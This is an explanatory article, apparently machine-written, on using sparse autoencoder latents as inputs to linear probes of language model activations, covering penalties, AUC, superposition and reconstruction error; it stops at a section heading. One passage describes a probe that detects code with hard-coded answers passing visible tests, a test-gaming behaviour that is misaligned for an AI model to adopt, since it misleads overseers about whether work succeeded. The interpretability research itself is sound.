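# Sparse autoencoder features as an inductive bias for linear probes of language model activations

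## What linear probes and sparse autoencoders are

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal state as input and predicts something about the text or image the network is processing. Researchers use probes on language models to find out whether a model's internal state carries particular information, such as the tense of a verb or the truth of a statement. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without any labels, to rewrite that internal state as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, adopted SAEs hoping that each direction would stand for one concept that a person can recognise. A practical question is whether a probe classifies better on the SAE's rewriting of the internal state than on the internal state itself.

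### Activations and dense probes

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of d numbers for every token, called the activation, a. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, d is 768. The vector usually comes from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

To build a dense probe for some concept, a researcher collects texts with labels (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not), runs each text through the model, saves one activation per text and fits a logistic regression:

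p = sigmoid(w·a + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here w is a list of d weights, b is a number and p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability assigned to the correct label), while the language model stays frozen. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

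With 768 weights and a few hundred labelled texts, many choices of w will usually separate the training examples perfectly, but many of them will do badly on new texts, so the training loss normally includes a penalty on the weights. An L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of their absolute values, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

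An L2 penalty shrinks all the weights but leaves few at exactly zero, because w² is almost flat near zero and so the penalty has little effect on a weight that is already small. The slope of |w| stays the same however small the weight gets, so an L1 penalty sets a weight to exactly zero unless the weight improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Suppose a single weight's best value without a penalty is c, and the misfit grows as (w − c)²/2. An L2 penalty of (λ/2)w² moves the optimum to c/(1 + λ). If c is positive, an L1 penalty of λ|w| moves the optimum to c − λ, or to zero if c is smaller than λ. With λ = 1, weights of 3 and 0.5 become 1.5 and 0.25 under L2, but 2 and 0 under L1.

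L1 and L2 penalties also differ when two inputs carry the same information. L2 splits the weight evenly between them, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1² + 0². The L1 penalty is the same whether the weight is split evenly or placed entirely on one input.

Each penalty is an example of an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. L2 favours many small weights, while L1 favours a few larger ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of probe on 113 classification datasets, using an L2 penalty for the dense logistic regressions and an L1 penalty for the SAE probes.

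### Scoring a probe with AUC

The usual score for these probes is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The curve plots the share of positives the probe catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for a positive prediction changes. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

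It is easy to compute by hand. Suppose a probe gives two positive examples the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative examples the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a positive and a negative. The positive at 0.9 beats all three negatives. The positive at 0.4 beats the negatives at 0.3 and 0.1 but loses to the one at 0.7. That makes five wins out of six, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half a win.)

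Accuracy on the same five examples depends on the cut-off. The probe gets three of five right at 0.5 and four at 0.35. The AUC is 0.83 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### Sparse autoencoders

The motivation for SAEs is that single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause of such mixtures is superposition, in which the model uses overlapping directions to encode more concepts than an activation has dimensions. Undoing superposition means recovering the values of many concepts from a much smaller number of activation values. Bricken and colleagues explain that this is possible only because the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at any one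 time.

An SAE attempts the recovery with two matrices, E and D, and two bias vectors:

encoder: z = σ(E a + b_E)

decoder: â = D z + b_D

The encoder turns the d numbers of the activation a into a code z with W numbers, where W is normally much larger than d. Each coordinate of z is a latent. The decoder then approximates the activation by â, the sum of the columns of D, each multiplied by the value of its latent. These columns are the SAE's dictionary, with one direction per latent. The reconstruction error is a − â, the part of the activation that the decoder fails to reproduce.

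Many papers call the latents "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent. This usage is better because training doesn't guarantee that the latents match those concepts.

The training loss has two parts:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty S that grows as the code becomes less sparse. For a given width and training method, a sparser code normally means a worse reconstruction. Training uses no labels, only billions of activations from ordinary text.

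Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty for S, the sum of the latents' values. This penalty removes small latents but also shrinks large ones, just as it shrank a weight of 3 to 2 in the probe calculation above, and the shrinkage harms the reconstruction. Halving the encoder's output and doubling the length of the dictionary directions would also halve the penalty while leaving â unchanged, so the usual practice is to hold every direction at length 1. The alternative is to penalise L0, the number of non-zero latents, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) did directly in *Jumping Ahead*. Because this count changes in jumps, it gives no gradient to follow, so they had to estimate how the average loss would change with the cut-off below which a latent becomes zero.

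Designs also differ in σ, the function that makes the code sparse, usually called the "activation function" (unrelated to the activation a). ReLU, the original choice, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought TopK to language models. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned positive threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

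JumpReLU uses a threshold to remove false positives. The encoder's output for a direction is often high when the concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through. Lowering the bias would remove them, but it would also reduce every true signal by the same amount. The threshold sets the low values to zero and leaves the higher ones unchanged.

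For example, a toy SAE with d = 2 and W = 3 could have dictionary directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), no biases, and an encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. For the activation a = (2, 0.3), the dot products are 2, 0.3 and −1.44. ReLU gives the code (2, 0.3, 0), which reconstructs a exactly with two active latents. TopK with K = 1 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both give (2, 0, 0), which reconstructs a as (2, 0), with a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. Under an L0 penalty with λ = 0.1, the first code has a loss of 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 and the second has a loss of 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19. The second loss is slightly lower, so training would favour dropping the small component.

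### Width and L0

An SAE's width, W, is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents that are non-zero on a token. The L0 penalty shares the name because it also counts active latents. One of the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small has a width of 32,768 and an L0 of 32, so it represents each 768-number activation with 32 active latents, about one in a thousand.

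Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. An SAE's width can overstate how many latents it uses, because some stop responding to any input during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in this sense without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

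Most people who train SAE probes download an existing SAE, since training one takes far more compute than training the probe. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million. Training them used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. The release includes over 2,000 SAEs if versions with different L0 are counted separately. Google's successor suite, Gemma Scope 2, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

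### From a text to an SAE probe

In one task from Kantamneni and colleagues, a probe predicts from an athlete's name whether the person plays basketball. "Jimmy Butler" is labeled 1 and "Steve Balboni" is labeled 0. The language model, Gemma 2 9B, processes each name, and the researcher saves the last token's activation at one layer. Training a dense probe requires only these labels and activations.

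For an SAE probe, the encoder turns this activation into a code of, say, 16,000 latents, nearly all of them zero. The researcher keeps the k latents whose values differ most between the two classes in the training data, then fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which learns one weight for each. With k = 16, a common setting in the study, the probe has 16 weights and a constant. A probe can also use every token in a text by pooling the tokens' values.

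This procedure uses labels only to choose the latents and to fit the final regression. The SAE was trained before the basketball task was chosen. An SAE probe is linear in the code z but not in the activation a, because σ sets most of the code to zero. The classification does not use the decoder.

### Early work on probes and sparsity

Linear probes come from research on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image networks. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network, because the probes measure it without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% on the input to 31% at the last block measured, rarely rising from one measured point to the next.

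Alain and Bengio noted that this result looks paradoxical, because a layer computes its output from the layer below and so cannot contain more information about the label than that layer did. The information instead becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth. Likewise, an SAE computes its code z only from the activation a, so z cannot contain information about the label that is not already in a. Any advantage SAE probes have must come from z putting that information in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

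Sparse probing of language models is older than the SAEs that now supply its inputs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most k neurons to detect more than 100 properties of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They described the limit on k as an inductive bias towards simple probes with little capacity to memorise accidental correlations. With k = 1, the method picks out single neurons. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether a text is Python code. In early layers, combinations of neurons represented compound words such as "social security", and each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated things.

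Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons inside the layers rather than the residual stream because each neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. This doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect a probe restricted to a few of them to do well. An SAE supplies a new set of coordinates for the residual stream that are sparse by construction.

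In 2024, Gao and colleagues used individual SAE latents as probes to measure SAE quality, which the field had no agreed way to do. They reasoned that a good SAE should contain latents for concepts that people already expect to find. They assembled 61 binary classification tasks, including the sentiment of product reviews and the occupations of people on Wikidata. For each task, they fitted a separate logistic regression to each latent and recorded the lowest cross-entropy. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU ones, and the scores for GPT-4 improved during SAE training, although that training used no labels. Gao and colleagues call the measure noisy and say it relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural.

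Gao and colleagues used the best single coordinate of the residual stream as their baseline, which scored 0.600 on GPT-4. (Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time would score 0.693.) The SAEs beat it, but this is little evidence about how they compare with dense probes. The test used the latents' values before σ, each of which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the suitably normalised activation. A probe on one latent was therefore a dense probe with its direction fixed in advance, and a probe on one coordinate was a dense probe with a single non-zero weight. A dense probe free to use any weights would fit the training data at least as well as either. Gao and colleagues did not include one because their aim was to rank SAEs against each other.

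### The question and three views of it

The question is whether a linear classifier trained on SAE latents predicts the labels of new texts better than a dense probe trained on the same labelled examples. One view is that it should, because a sparse basis is a useful prior: a concept spread across hundreds of activation coordinates may need only a handful of latents, and a probe with less to learn may need fewer labels. A second view is that the raw activations are enough, because a dense probe can already find any direction it needs and an SAE can only lose information. A third view is that sparse coding is the right idea but current SAE dictionaries are too poor to show its benefit.

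## Why a sparse basis might help a probe

Two arguments favour SAE probes. The statistical argument is that a probe needs fewer labelled examples when the answer depends on only a few of its inputs. The geometric argument is that a language model can store a concept in a form that no dense probe can decode accurately, but that a method exploiting sparsity could.

### How many labels each penalty needs

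Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, asked how many labelled examples logistic regression needs when most of its inputs have nothing to do with the label. Suppose there are n inputs, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and a good classifier exists that uses only r of them, with no weight larger than K. Ng proved that, with probability 1 − δ, L1 logistic regression comes within ε of that classifier's cross-entropy if the number of examples is of the order of

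log n × (a polynomial in r, K, 1/ε and log(1/δ))

The irrelevant inputs enter only through the logarithm, so doubling their number adds a constant to log n instead of doubling it.

L2 logistic regression has no such guarantee, because rotating the data doesn't affect its predictions. Suppose someone applies the same rotation to every training and test input. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every dot product w·x and the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the best solution rotates with the data and the predictions stay the same. This isn't true of L1 logistic regression, because rotation can change the sum of the weights' absolute values. The absolute values of the weights (1, 0) sum to 1, but rotating the weights by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), whose absolute values sum to 1.41.

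Ng showed that any rotation-invariant learner can need a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, n, even when the label depends on only one of them. The proof starts from a known result in learning theory that at least one linear classification problem with n inputs requires on the order of n/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. The correct direction in that problem may be a mixture of all n inputs, but the problem can be rotated so that the direction lines up with the first input. The label then depends only on whether that input exceeds a cut-off, which ought to be easy to learn, but a rotation-invariant learner does exactly as badly as it did before the rotation.

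The same result applies to support vector machines with the usual kernels, neural networks whose random starting weights favour no direction, and any method that begins by projecting the data onto its principal components. Replacing the logistic regression in a dense probe with one of these would therefore not avoid the problem.

Ng also ran simulations with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs. When only one input was relevant, adding irrelevant inputs quickly raised the error of L2 logistic regression towards 50%, the error rate of random guessing, but barely changed the error of L1 logistic regression. L1 also had lower error when three inputs were relevant, and when every input was relevant but each had half the weight of the one before.

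For a probe on Gemma 2 9B, the activation has d = 3,584 numbers, and one of the Gemma Scope SAEs turns it into W = 131,072 latents. The natural logarithm of 131,072 is about 11.8. Ng's theorems then give these terms:

| Inputs to the probe | Penalty | How the number of examples scales |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 activation coordinates | L2 | up to 3,584 in the worst case |
| 3,584 activation coordinates | L1 | 8.2 × polynomial in r, where r may be in the thousands |
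| 131,072 latents | L2 | up to 131,072 in the worst case |
| 131,072 latents | L1 | 11.8 × polynomial in r, where r may be small |

The figures of 12 for an SAE probe and 3,584 for a dense probe are scaling terms, so they can't be read as the number of labels each probe needs. The L1 figure omits very large constants from the proof. With one relevant latent, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, Ng's inequalities taken literally would require more than ten billion examples, although 100 were plenty in his simulations. The L2 figure is for the worst case, and real activations may be much easier to learn from if most of their variation lies along a few directions.

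Moving from 131,072 latents to 1,048,576 raises the logarithm only from 11.8 to 13.9, so a wider dictionary adds little to the number of training examples needed. That number grows much faster with the number of relevant latents, r, roughly as the fourth power in Ng's proof. The table also shows that the advantage comes from combining the L1 penalty with the SAE. An L1 penalty on raw activations has no obvious reason to work, and an L2 penalty on all the latents has a worse guarantee than an ordinary dense probe.

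A sparse basis can help a probe find a concept by elimination. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 114. If a concept matches exactly one latent, and that latent fires whenever the concept is present, one positive example rules out all but the 114 or so latents active on it, and a second leaves only those active on both. Elimination is slower in practice because real texts from one dataset share many latents. A dense probe's candidates can't be narrowed down this way, because they are a continuum of directions in 3,584 dimensions and nearly every coordinate of every activation is non-zero.

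### The two penalties as priors

Another way to see what the penalties do is to treat them as beliefs about the weights before any labels arrive. By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights given the data are those that maximise

log(probability of the labels given w) + log(prior probability of w)

Minimising the total cross-entropy plus λ times the sum of squared weights finds the most probable weights given the data, assuming each weight has a normal prior with density proportional to exp(−λw²). Using the sum of absolute weights instead corresponds to a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−λ|w|). The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal, which fits the L1 penalty's tendency to produce a few large weights.

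A probe on the 3,584 activation coordinates could have a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, or it could have 3,584 weights of about 0.0167. Both probes have a sum of squares of 1, so the normal prior makes them equally probable. Their absolute sums are 1 and about 60, so the Laplace prior with λ = 1 makes the probe with one nonzero weight about e⁵⁹ times more probable.

An L1 penalty builds in the assumption that the concept lies along a few of the coordinate axes. This assumption is hard to justify for the residual stream's own axes, but the SAE's axes may line up with concepts. If they do, the penalty favors accurate probes even before training on any labels.

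### Linear representation and linear readability

The geometric argument begins with the possibility that dense probes miss some concepts however many labels they have. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Let there be m concepts, and let cᵢ be the value of concept i on some input. A model represents the concepts linearly if the activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

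a = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

A concept is linearly readable (Garg and colleagues say "linearly accessible") if there is also a direction uᵢ for which uᵢ·a is close to cᵢ on every input. Substituting the first equation gives

uᵢ·a = cᵢ(uᵢ·vᵢ) + the sum of cⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ) over all other concepts j

The last sum is interference from other concepts. If the concept directions are linearly independent, which requires m ≤ d, some set of readout directions removes the interference completely. Under superposition, m > d, so some interference is unavoidable.

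The amount of overlap a probe can tolerate depends on s, the number of concepts active at once. Suppose all values lie between −1 and 1, and the error must stay below ε. In the worst case, the errors from the s active concepts all have the same sign and add up, so each overlap uᵢ·vⱼ must be below about ε/s. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is of the order of √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/s gives a d of the order of s² log m / ε². Garg and colleagues proved that d can't be much smaller for any arrangement of directions, since it must be at least of the order of (s²/log s) × log(m/s).

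A nonlinear decoder needs far fewer dimensions than a linear readout. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, shows that s × log(m/s) dimensions, up to a constant factor, are enough to recover s active concepts out of m. The decoder looks for the concept values that reproduce the whole activation with the smallest sum of absolute values. Because it estimates all the active concepts together, it can attribute interference to the concepts that cause it, whereas a linear readout only works if the interference is small.

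Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put numbers into the two formulas. For a million concepts with s = 100 active at once, and ignoring constants:

- nonlinear recovery: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions
- linear recovery: (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) ≈ 20,000 dimensions

They point out that a typical activation size of 4,096 lies between the two. Gemma 2 9B's size of 3,584 does too. At d = 3,584, the same formulas allow about 35 active concepts (s) with linear recovery and about 470 with nonlinear recovery.

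This is weaker evidence against dense probes than it looks, because the linear bound requires all million concepts to be readable on every possible combination of 100 concepts. If a model has too few dimensions, the proof shows only that at least one concept must be unreadable on some combination, and that may not be the concept a researcher cares about.

Typical combinations of concepts are also much easier to read out than the worst ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, analysed random concept directions with a fixed set of active concepts. Interference terms with random signs mostly cancel, so their sum grows with √s instead of s. A d on the order of s log m is then enough for all the readouts to be accurate with high probability. For a single concept with s = 100, d = 3,584 and no other noise, the same inequality gives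 about a 2% chance of an error above 0.5.

Real concept directions are not random, and the connection to language models remains speculative, as Vompa acknowledges. Concepts that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, and the interference between them then helps a linear readout. This interference doesn't help with unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". The geometric argument is therefore most plausible for texts that combine concepts in ways the probe's training data did not.

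### A worked example with three concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional activation that represents three concepts, of which at most two are active at once. The probe has to predict whether c₁ is above 0.5. It is trained on examples that contain concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, and tested on examples that contain concepts 1 and 3.

To work through it, let the directions be v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−1, −1), let active concepts take values between 0 and 1, and write the activation as a = (x, y). The three pairs then give:

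- concepts 1 and 2: a = (c₁, c₂), so c₁ = x
- concepts 2 and 3: a = (−c₃, c₂ − c₃), so x is negative, and c₁ = 0
- concepts 1 and 3: a = (c₁ − c₃, −c₃), so c₁ = x − y

On the training pairs, the rule "x is above 0.5" is always correct, and with enough training examples, any accurate dense probe must end up close to this rule. On the test pair, x is c₁ − c₃ instead of c₁. If c₁ = 0.9 and c₃ = 0.8, the activation is (0.1, −0.8), and the probe gives the wrong answer because 0.1 is below 0.5.

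If c₁ and c₃ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe correctly classifies only a quarter of the positives in the test data. Its AUC is still about 0.85, because x tends to rise with c₁ even when concept 3 interferes. Much of the error comes from a misplaced cut-off, which does not affect AUC.

Adding the missing pair to the training data would not fully solve the problem. The correct boundary is the line x = 0.5 where y is positive and the line x − y = 0.5 where y is negative. A dense probe cannot match the bend at y = 0 because its boundary is always a straight line. The bend comes from compressing the three-dimensional space of concept values, where the boundary is flat, into two dimensions.

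A sparse decoder can easily decode the activation (0.1, −0.8). Using concepts 1 and 2 would require c₂ = −0.8, and using concepts 2 and 3 would require c₃ = −0.1. Negative values are impossible here, so the decoder must use concepts 1 and 3, with c₁ = 0.9 and c₃ = 0.8.

### What the encoder's threshold adds

An SAE probe can also draw a bent boundary, because ReLU latents are not linear in the activation a. For example, a latent with value max(0, x), where x is the first coordinate of a, is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (−1, 0). If it were linear, its value at their sum, (0, 1), would be 1 + 0 = 1, but it is 0. The boundary of a probe that adds up several such latents can bend wherever one of them becomes active.

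Suppose an SAE has the latents max(0, x), max(0, −x) and max(0, −y), and a probe gives them the weights 1, −1 and 1. Its score is x + max(0, −y). This equals c₁ whenever concept 1 is active and is never above zero when concepts 2 and 3 are active, so a cut-off of 0.5 classifies all three pairs correctly. For the activation (0.1, −0.8), the score is 0.1 − 0 + 0.8 = 0.9.

A single latent would not have been enough. ReLU and JumpReLU never turn a larger input into a smaller output, so a latent is active exactly when the weighted sum inside its encoder exceeds some cut-off. A dense probe with the same weights and that cut-off would detect the same inputs. Garg and colleagues proved on this basis that giving every linear readout a bias and an activation function of this kind leaves their lower bound in place. (TopK is different, since whether a latent survives also depends on the values of the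 others.)

For this reason, the gap between 920 and 20,000 dimensions doesn't apply to SAE probes. That gap is between linear readouts and algorithms that solve for the whole sparse code of each input, and an SAE encoder does much less than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) draws the same contrast between its small networks, which use one linear transformation and one nonlinearity, and compressed-sensing algorithms, which can use arbitrary computation. Vompa also groups standard SAEs, including TopK ones, with linear methods.

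A probe that can express the right boundary may still not learn it. In the three-concept example, the latent max(0, −y) is zero in every training example that contains concept 1, so nothing in the training data would lead the probe to give it a positive weight. The probe would probably fail on the new pair, as the dense probe did. To generalise from the two training pairs, it would need a code that already isolates concept 1 in one latent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that, in their version of the example, SAEs did not produce such a code, but an algorithm that solved for the sparse code of each input did.

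### What must hold for an SAE probe to win

The statistical argument needs four things to be true:

- a few latents carry the concept
- those latents fire reliably when the concept is present
- the selection step finds them
- labels are scarce enough for a prior to matter

The SAE training loss favours codes with few active latents per token, but this does not guarantee that a few latents carry the concept. A dictionary might have separate latents for football, tennis, rowing and dozens of other sports, and none for sport in general. Every token would still have a sparse code, but a probe for "this text is about sport" would need all those latents. Kantamneni and colleagues hypothesise that a small number of latents encodes the concept, so they restrict the probe to k latents.

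An earlier post by Subhash and Josh, that paper's lead authors, offers some support for treating this as the crucial condition. They found that whether a single latent could do the task roughly predicted how well the SAE probe did against dense baselines. The paper has since replaced the post and is more negative about SAE probes in general. Where no latent matches the concept, the SAE probe is also hurt by the loss of any signal the encoder discarded.

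A latent can match a concept on familiar texts and still fail to fire on others. Subhash and Josh found one that detected the phrase "control group" in English text with an AUC of 1, but did not fire on the Spanish, German or French translations. They attribute this to the SAE's mostly English training data. Sparsity makes such failures worse, because a probe with a single latent has no other input to use when that latent stays at zero.

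Selecting the relevant latents also takes labeled data. Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by the difference between their average values in the two classes, and with 131,072 latents, some irrelevant ones will show a large difference by chance. To estimate roughly how many labels are needed to avoid selecting these, suppose there are N examples, half of them positive, and each latent has a standard deviation of σ within each class. An irrelevant latent's difference then has a standard error of 2σ/√N. If the noise is roughly normal, the largest of 131,072 such differences will be at most about five standard errors, or 10σ/√N. A relevant latent whose true difference is Δ will therefore reliably rank above the irrelevant ones once N exceeds about 100 × (σ/Δ)².

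That is 25 examples for a strong latent with Δ = 2σ and 400 for a weak one with Δ = σ/2. The number grows only with the logarithm of the width, in line with Ng's result, but it is not negligible. The true number may be larger, because the noise in rarely firing latents is far from normal. The ranking also doesn't divide by σ, so a noisy latent with large values can displace a reliable one with small values.

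The last condition is that labels are scarce. The prior contributes a fixed amount to the log-probability of a set of weights, while the labels' contribution grows with every example. With enough labels the prior hardly matters, so Kantamneni and colleagues did not expect SAE probes to have much of an advantage on large, balanced datasets. The prior could also help when some labels are wrong. Subhash and Josh suggest that a probe limited to a small set of meaningful latents will be less able to fit mislabelled examples. For instance, if the main latent available responds to ungrammatical sentences, the probe has few other ways to fit a grammatical sentence labelled ungrammatical.

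A sparse basis helps a probe only when there are few enough labels for the prior to matter but enough to pick the right latents out of 131,072. This range may be wide for a concept with one strong latent. If a concept has only weak latents, a dense probe may already do well with the number of labels needed to select them reliably.

The geometric argument applies even when labels are plentiful. If the correct boundary is curved, a dense probe will keep making some of the same mistakes however many labels it gets. SAE probes should then keep their advantage as labels accumulate, or gain one when test texts combine concepts in new ways, whereas an advantage that comes from a better prior should shrink with more labels.

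## Why probing the raw activations may be enough

An SAE can lose information about the label but can't add any. A dense probe on the raw activations may also need far fewer labels than in Ng's worst case. Finally, SAEs tend to spread a single concept over many latents, so a probe limited to a few latents captures it poorly.

### What the encoder can lose

Since the code z depends only on the activation a, a result called the data processing inequality gives, for any label y,

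I(y; z) ≤ I(y; a)

where I(y; x) is the mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about y from knowing x. The two sides are equal only if z keeps everything in a that bears on the label.

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the toy SAE described earlier gives the activations (2, 0.3) and (2, −0.3) the same code, (2, 0, 0). If the label is whether the second coordinate is positive, a dense probe with weights (0, 1) separates them. Any classifier whose only input is the code, linear or not, gives them the same score.

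The inequality applies to the best classifier of any kind, so it doesn't prove that a dense probe outperforms an SAE probe. The SAE may make the remaining information easier to use, as with the bent boundary in the three-concept example. The SAE probe does better only if this gain outweighs the loss of information.

One way to measure the loss is to train one linear probe on a and another on the reconstruction â. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, did this in 2025 for probes that detect harmful requests. Replacing the activations with Gemma Scope reconstructions lowered AUC by only 0.0018 on test texts similar to the training texts, but by 0.048 on texts of a different kind. A probe on the latents could do somewhat better than one on â, because w·â is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, and a probe on the latents can use other weights.

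### Effective dimension

Ng's worst case, in which the number of labels needed grows in proportion to d, is too pessimistic for activations that vary mostly along a few directions.

To see why, measure the activations along their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions along which they are uncorrelated. Rotating the inputs doesn't change an L2 probe's predictions, so this is only a change of description. Let qᵢ be the variance of the labelled activations along direction i, and let cᵢ be the best weight without a penalty. Under a squared-error loss, which is simpler than cross-entropy but behaves similarly here, the misfit grows as qᵢ(wᵢ − cᵢ)²/2. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)wᵢ² moves the optimum to

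wᵢ = cᵢ × qᵢ/(qᵢ + λ)

The penalty barely changes a weight along a direction with variance far above λ, and almost removes one along a direction with variance far below it. The effective dimension is the sum of these fractions:

d_eff = q₁/(q₁ + λ) + q₂/(q₂ + λ) + … + q_d/(q_d + λ)

The effective dimension d_eff measures how many directions the penalty leaves free. With N examples, the extra error from fitting noise in the labels is at most about d_eff/N times the variance of that noise. The number of labels needed to keep this error small therefore grows with d_eff instead of the full dimension d.

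Suppose, for example, that d = 3,584 and the variance along the i-th direction is 1/i². With λ = 0.0001, the effective dimension is about 154, compared with about 2,940 if the same total variance were spread evenly over all directions. This reduction is consistent with Ng's theorem. Rotating the activations rotates these directions but doesn't change the variances along them, so an L2 probe benefits from the unequal variances even though its penalty treats all coordinate axes alike.

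The saving depends on the concept lying mostly along high-variance directions. In the same illustration, the variance along the 1,000th direction is 0.000001, and the probe keeps only 1% of the weight it would need there. Lowering λ to 0.000001 keeps half of the weight but raises the effective dimension to about 1,300. (These are variances among the labelled texts, so a concept that is rare in ordinary text can still have a large variance if half the examples contain it.)

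Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They trained logistic regressions on Gemma 2 9B activations for true and false statements, with no penalty and with three L2 penalties of increasing strength. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, even though the 30 top-ranked latents under the strongest penalty barely overlapped with those of the unpenalised probe. A heavy penalty apparently barely reduced training accuracy because many different directions fitted the labels. However, training accuracy doesn't show how well the probes would do on new texts or how many labels they needed.

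SAEs may not help with a concept that has a small variance either, since squared reconstruction error rewards an SAE for capturing large components first. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". When two attributes of a sentence mattered for the task, SAEs trained on such sentences tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion and reproduced it in small artificial models.

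### Splitting a probe's score

The reconstruction error e = a − â makes it possible to calculate how much of a particular dense probe's score the SAE preserves. Since a = â + e, the score before adding the constant b is

w·a = w·â + w·e

Tiwari and colleagues calculated both terms for a probe that other researchers had trained on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The probe separates correct code from code with hard-coded answers, which passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. Its score, w·a, was 3.84, of which 1.00 (26%) came from the SAE's reconstruction and 2.84 from the error.

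They then removed the contributions of the 50 latents that best accounted for the probe's score. This flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the original activation. Removing 100 latents flipped at most 4.5% of predictions on the original activation. An analysis of the SAE's latents would thus have missed most of what determined this probe's output.

Tiwari and colleagues reported the code probe as a boundary case, where their method failed its preliminary check. For their main truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the activations and a normalised squared error of 0.21. These figures describe whole activations, so we can't infer from them how much of one probe's score survives reconstruction. The error contains about a fifth of the variance, which could include nearly all the signal along a single direction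 out of 3,584.

The 26% also doesn't measure how much information about the label the SAE kept. Any part of w·e that is the same for correct and hard-coded solutions shifts every score equally, so it doesn't help separate the two kinds of solution. A new probe trained on the latents might also find other directions that carry the label and the SAE reconstructs well. The example shows that an SAE can miss most of what one dense probe uses, but an SAE probe trained on the same task might still have worked.

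### How one concept spreads over many latents

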